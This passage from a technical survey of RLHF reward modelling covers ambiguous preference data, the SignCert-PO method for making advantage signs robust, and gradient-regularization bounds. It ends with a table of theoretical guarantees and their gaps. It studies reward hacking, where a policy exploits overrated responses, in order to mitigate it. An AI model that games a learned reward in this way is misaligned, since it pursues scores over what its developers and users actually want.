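In a second simulation, Luo and colleagues replaced the preference probabilities of 10 to 80 per cent of the comparisons with values between 0.4 and 0.6. Regret on clean test data rose with the share replaced. They suggest that developers may need to filter out ambiguous comparisons. Filtering makes sense when the ambiguity comes from careless labelling, as it does in the simulation. But if two responses really are almost equally good, deleting their comparison discards evidence that their scores should be close.

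The margin condition also offers little protection against over-optimisation. It concerns how clearly people prefer the best response, whereas an optimised policy fails by finding a bad response that the reward model scores highly. In the citation example, annotators might reject c nearly every time if they were asked to judge it.

### When a policy update reverses

Another approach is to take the reward model as given and ask how sensitive the policy's training is to changes in it. In GRPO, a response's advantage is its score minus the average score of the group sampled for the same prompt. The response's contribution to the update raises its probability if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative, so a scoring error that flips the advantage's sign pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

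Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calculate the smallest change to the reward model that would flip the sign. Let the score be w · h + b, where h is the last hidden state, and let h̄ be the average hidden state in the group. The advantage is then A = w · (h − h̄). Changing w by a vector v changes the advantage by v · (h − h̄), which is largest when v points along h − h̄. The smallest change that can flip the sign therefore has length

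Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖.

The formula is exact for changes to the last layer. An approximate version covers changes to all the parameters, but it requires a separate gradient for each response, which the team found infeasible for larger reward models. In tests on a 1-billion-parameter model, the last-layer formula still predicted which signs would survive random changes to the whole network, with a rank correlation of 0.72.

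Their training method, SignCert-PO, multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. Suppose two responses have an advantage of 0.5, but their hidden states lie at distances of 1 and 10 from the group average, so their values of Δ are 0.5 and 0.05. At ε = 0.1 the multipliers are 0.8 and −1, so the first response keeps most of its weight and the second response's contribution reverses. The method sets ε in each batch so that a fixed share of responses have negative multipliers.

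The team tested it with gold reward models on Reddit summaries and on AlpacaFarm's general instructions. The table gives win rates against reference answers. The fourth column shows the best of three other methods, one of them an ensemble.

| Task and policy | Before training | GRPO variant | Best other method | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
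| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 78.3% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

The gains are large for the smallest Pythia model and for the smaller Qwen model on instructions. On summaries, the same Qwen model did no better than with ordinary GRPO. The differences for the 3-billion-parameter model are mostly within the variation between runs. The team chose every method's settings by gold win rate, which a developer without a gold model could not do. With a very small KL penalty, gold reward collapsed under SignCert-PO too.

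A large Δ shows that the sign of A is stable, but the sign can still be wrong. Since A equals ‖w‖ ‖h − h̄‖ times the cosine of the angle between w and h − h̄, Δ is ‖w‖ times the absolute value of that cosine. An overrated response whose h lies far from h̄ in the direction of w therefore has the largest possible Δ.

The citation example has only one feature, so Δ is 1 for all three responses. In a group containing each response once, the scores 0, 1 and 3 average 1.33. The best response, b, therefore has a negative advantage, and the worst, c, has a positive one. Both signs are wrong, but this can't be detected from the values of Δ. Ono and colleagues acknowledge that one large error can shift the group average and flip the signs of other responses' advantages.

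A related theorem connects robustness with accuracy. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume that the true reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between responses. If the reward model separates two responses within distance δ by more than K, and K exceeds Lδ, it must be wrong about that pair. When a share P of the policy's own pairs are like this, the reward model's Bradley–Terry loss on those pairs exceeds the true reward's loss by at least

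2 (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² P.

With K = 3, Lδ = 0.5 and P = 10 per cent, the excess is at least 0.022. The team uses this bound to justify steering the policy away from sharp peaks in the learned reward. The step linking flat optima to fewer such pairs assumes a normally distributed policy over continuous actions, and it is unclear how to measure distance between texts.

Ackermann and colleagues also note that the theory doesn't rule out flat regions where the reward is wrong. In the citation example, the learned reward rises by 1 per citation, and the true reward changes just as fast from one response to the next. The learned reward doesn't change suspiciously sharply between any pair of responses, so the lower bound is zero, even though c's score is 4 points too high.

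### Guarantees and their limits

The table lists the main guarantees from earlier sections, followed by the four from this section. None establishes all four claims for a fine-tuned language model.

| Guarantee | Model class | Main assumption | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low enough error on the data gives low regret | Any reward function | The data give every response positive probability | Realistic error levels when some responses are very rare |
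| Regret is at most η/2 × coverage factor × error variance | Any reward function | The policy is exactly optimal for the learned reward | Calculating the factor without knowing the true reward |
| Data smoothing estimates a pair's win probability accurately | A separate score for each response | One pair with many, mixed comparisons | Pairs compared once; neural networks |
| Best-of-n overestimates from an ensemble are limited | Any ensemble | Errors centred on zero with light tails | Biases that all members share |
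| Pessimistic training nearly matches any well-covered policy | Bounded rewards that include the true one | Exact solution; minimum and maximum can change places | Gradient training of a neural network |
| Minimax play approaches a saddle point | Simulators, as predicted distributions | Payoff convex in the predictions | Network weights; human comparisons |
| Bilevel training approaches a stationary point | Smooth reward models and policies | A PL condition or a regularised policy | Global minima; regret |
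| Symmetric losses give a policy better than the reference | All reward functions | Best possible fit; label errors unrelated to content | Regret against the best policy |
| A correlated proxy ensures a minimum improvement | Rewards with a given correlation with the proxy | The correlation is known | Responses the reference policy never produces |
| The convex–concave procedure never raises the loss | Differences of convex functions | Exact solution of each convex problem | Global minima |
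| A convex problem has the same minimum as the network | Two-layer ReLU networks | Enough hidden units; all activation patterns | Fine-tuning a deep network |
| COALA's excess loss falls like 1/k² | Last layer on fixed features | Accelerated gradient descent | The AdamW version used in practice; regret |
| SPO+ is an upper bound on decision regret | Any set of scores | True values are available | Data that contain only comparisons |
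| Envelope sampling minimises worst-case coverage | A chosen set of plausible rewards | The true reward is in the set | Larger errors in the current judge |
| Gradient descent converges linearly | Linear rewards with bounded weights | Comparisons vary in every feature direction | Changing features; accuracy beyond the data |
| Reward error and regret shrink with more data | Deep ReLU networks | Smooth reward; exact fit; comparisons connect all responses | Optimisation; responses missing from the data |
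| An advantage keeps its sign within a known radius | Linear last layer | Only the last layer changes | Whether the sign was right; later updates |
| Sharp reward differences imply excess loss | Any reward model | True reward changes slowly with distance | Errors that vary smoothly |
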